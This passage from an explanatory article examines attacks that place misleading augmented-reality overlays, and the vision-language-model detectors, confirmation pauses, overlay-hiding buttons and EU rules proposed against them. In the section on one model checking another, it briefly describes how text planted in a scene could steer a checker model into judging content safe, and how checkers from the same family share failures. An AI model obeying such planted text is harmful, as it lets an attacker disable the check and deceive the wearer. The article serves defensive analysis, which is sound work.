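Overall, VIM-Sense was right in 88.94% of cases, compared with 86.95% without text recognition, so reading the words separately helped only a little. The staged questions mattered far more, since accuracy fell to 62.83% when the researchers just asked the model whether the scene contained a manipulation. A simple comparison of the recognised words, with no vision-language model, was about as accurate, at 64.02%.

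VIM-Sense took 7.07 seconds on average from the appearance of an overlay to a decision. At 50 km/h, a car covers

(50 / 3.6) × 7.07 ≈ 98 m

in that time, so a driver who sees the false exit number may have turned off before the warning comes. A pedestrian would have walked about 10 m. The cook has a better chance, because finding the jar, opening it and pouring the sauce can easily take longer than seven seconds. Xiu and Gorlatova likewise consider the delay acceptable for slow tasks such as assembly training, and too long for driving.

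### False alarms when attacks are rare

VIM-Sense caught 215 of the 241 attacks (89.2%) and raised a false alarm for 24 of the 211 harmless overlays (11.4%). More than half of the overlays in the dataset were attacks, but the share in ordinary use would be much smaller. If r is the share of overlays that are attacks, s the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

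s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

Nobody knows r. If, for illustration, one overlay in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 overlays the detector would catch 89 of the 100 attacks and raise about 11,400 false alarms, so only one alarm in 128 would be real. Each day, someone who sees 200 overlays would get about 23 false alarms, but they would encounter an attack only once every five days. Most people would soon ignore the warnings or switch them off.

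Everyday overlays may cause fewer false alarms than the dataset's deliberately difficult ones. But even if the false-alarm rate were a tenth as high, only about one alarm in 14 would be real.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how the prompt describes the wearer. The standard prompt describes a person who isn't easily fooled and isn't affected by obvious or badly blended overlays. When Xiu and Gorlatova instead described someone easily fooled, VIM-Sense caught 13 more attacks but raised 101 more false alarms.

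The assumption that keeps false alarms down is doubtful, though, because the badly blended green box in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues still led most people to click too early. ViDDAR's separate mode for misleading overlays has the same weakness, since it counts an overlay as an attack only if it is well aligned, looks realistic and misrepresents the object. In a test on 114 pairs of images, this mode caught 84% of attacks and took 9.62 seconds per decision, and 26% of its alarms were false.

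### Newer detectors

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) tested 11 models on a related task. The 312 test videos show overlays from five kinds of application, such as navigation and shopping. In half of the videos, two overlays contradict each other, for example an arrow pointing left and text saying the restroom is on the right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

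| Model and input | Accuracy | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one frame | 88.1% | 19.3 s | 268 m |
| GPT-4o, three frames | 84.6% | 7.3 s | 101 m |
| GPT-4o, one frame | 79.2% | 5.9 s | 82 m |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, one frame | 58.0% | 4.1 s | 58 m |

The fastest model was barely better than guessing, and the most accurate took almost 20 seconds. Newer models may improve on both, but the approach would still need two overlays that disagree. An attacker who draws both the arrow and the text can make them agree on the wrong direction.

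*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) presents CADAR, a system that looks for changes over time instead. CADAR uses a vision-language model to list the objects in each frame and how they relate. It then compares each object with its earlier appearances and reports unusually large differences. Its warnings are easier to understand because the system can name the object and the kind of change. CADAR reached 80.1% accuracy on an extended set of 160 attack videos, compared with 69.4% for Gemini 2.5. The comparison is loose because the researchers scored CADAR frame by frame and Gemini once per video.

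CADAR needs frames of the scene from before the attack. Its accuracy on altered text rose from about 55% with three earlier frames to 80% with 11. If the jar's label already reads "sesame" when the cook first looks at it, CADAR has no unaltered version for comparison. It also performs poorly on changes to a single character, such as the exit number.

### One AI model checking another

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model labels jars and gets 5% wrong, and a second model checks the labels and misses 10.8% of the errors, which is VIM-Sense's miss rate for attacks. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.108 ≈ 0.5% of jars keep a wrong label. But if the checker tends to fail on the same jars and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of jars keep a wrong label. Such shared failures are likely when both models come from the same family or were trained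 on similar images.

An attacker can also target the checker. Printed text in a room can steer a vision-language model's answers, so a false sign could carry a line stating that the content is safe. None of the detectors' tests included text written to influence the checker.

Some failures occur without an attacker. In one of the 2026 videos, a virtual arrow led to a lift that was out of order. GPT-5 detected that the lift was not working but interpreted the arrow as pointing to another route, so it raised no alarm. In another video, it misclassified a notice that a discount had expired as a contradiction.

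Similar models can also make overlays more convincing. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Perceptual Quality Assessment and Autonomous Content Adjustment* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the size and placement of virtual objects to suit the scene, and 90% of participants agreed that the objects fitted in better. The same adjustments would make a false object easier to mistake for a real one.

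These are reasons to use a model only for questions that need one. The operating system has an exact record of which pixels an application has drawn, so identifying them doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Detectors that run as ordinary applications, as in the 2026 test, can't access that record and have to infer from the picture which objects are virtual.

### A pause before consequential actions

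A slow check matters less if the action can wait. Wang and colleagues propose that the operating system ask for confirmation before a consequential action, much as a phone asks before an application uses the camera. The request has to come from the operating system because a malicious application would leave it out. While the system waits for an answer, a checker could compare the overlays with a scan of the room.

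Because a pause costs time, it makes sense only when much is at stake. Assume again that one overlay in 1,000 is an attack and that the check catches 89.2% of attacks. A wait of 7.07 seconds is then worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than

7.07 / (0.001 × 0.892) ≈ 7,900 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. A large payment may well meet this condition. Touching a building block does not, and pausing for each of 200 overlays would cost the wearer almost 24 minutes a day.

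The headset can hold back a payment, a message or a link, but it can only warn against a physical action, such as a cook pouring sauce from a jar. Frequent confirmation requests would also teach people to confirm without reading. Wang and colleagues have not tested the idea, so it is unclear how many people would use the pause to check anything.

### Looking without overlays

The simplest check is to hide the overlays briefly. *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*, from heise online, mentions a "reality button" that hides them all, and Wang and colleagues suggest a similar mode that bypasses everything applications draw. The wearer of a passthrough headset would then see only the camera image, while the display on see-through glasses would show nothing.

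This check is almost immediate, needs no AI model and cannot raise a false alarm. It also shows what is under an overlay, which a mark of origin doesn't. Wang's participants would have seen the bin under its virtual flowers, and the cook would see the word "peanut" on the jar.

The button that hides overlays has to work outside the applications' control, or a malicious application could fake the result. If someone has replaced the whole camera image with a reconstruction, as in the SwitchAR experiment, hiding the objects drawn on top leaves the reconstruction in place. The wearer would have to take the headset off to see the real scene. The button also doesn't protect against a misleading note stuck to the jar, and it doesn't help a person who needs the assistant because they can't read the label.

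Its main weakness is that people have to think of pressing it, and none of Wang's participants at first suspected an attack. Wang and colleagues recommend teaching people that AR can deceive them, as companies warn people about fraudulent emails, but do not expect education alone to be enough. They also suggest cues that appear only when something is at stake, such as a shimmer on virtual objects near a hazard.

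A headset's operating system could also combine the clear view with the pause by hiding every overlay on the product for two seconds before a payment. In the shopping test, people would have seen two identical T-shirts at different prices just before choosing. Nobody has tested this combination, but it would not depend on the wearer's suspicion or on a detector's accuracy. Like the decision aids proposed against over-reliance, it would take some time and be less convenient.

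### Binding rules and guidance

Several duties in the EU's AI Act can apply to overlays that an AI system generates or selects, although the Act has no section on AR.

| Duty in the AI Act | Applies from | Relevance to overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 | An AI salesperson that deceives a wearer into a ruinous purchase |
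| Article 50 requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Professional users must disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for marking by systems already on the market | A realistic AI-generated object or person in the wearer's view |
| Article 14 requires that people can understand, override and stop high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | An AI overlay that guides a surgeon |

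In July 2026, an amendment postponed the original Act's dates for high-risk systems. Article 14 also requires design that helps people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement suits AR well, but most shopping and kitchen assistants are not high-risk systems, so the article will not cover them.

The ban on manipulation also has gaps. It doesn't cover an honest detection error, because that isn't a manipulative technique, or a minor loss, because the harm must be significant. It also doesn't cover a false "Closed" sign that someone draws with conventional software, because no AI system is involved. The EU's older ban on misleading commercial practices can fill part of this gap when a seller is responsible, because it applies whatever technology the seller uses. It would be the more obvious law to use against a shop that puts virtual stains on a competitor's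 shirts.

Much of the protection specific to overlays is guidance for developers. Microsoft's guidelines for the HoloLens advised developers to leave the real world visible, but the headset did not enforce this when Lebeck and colleagues examined it. Lebeck and colleagues took a rule against showing text messages in a moving car from US guidelines on driver distraction, which are also voluntary. US workplace regulations on keeping exit signs visible do bind employers, but they were written with physical obstructions in mind.

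Technical standards for headsets mainly concern the device. UL 8400, a North American safety standard for AR and VR equipment, covers hazards such as electric shock and fire, as well as strain from wearing the device. ISO/IEC 5927 gives guidance on setting up and using AR and VR safely. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A headset that meets both can still display a false label, such as "sesame" on peanut sauce.
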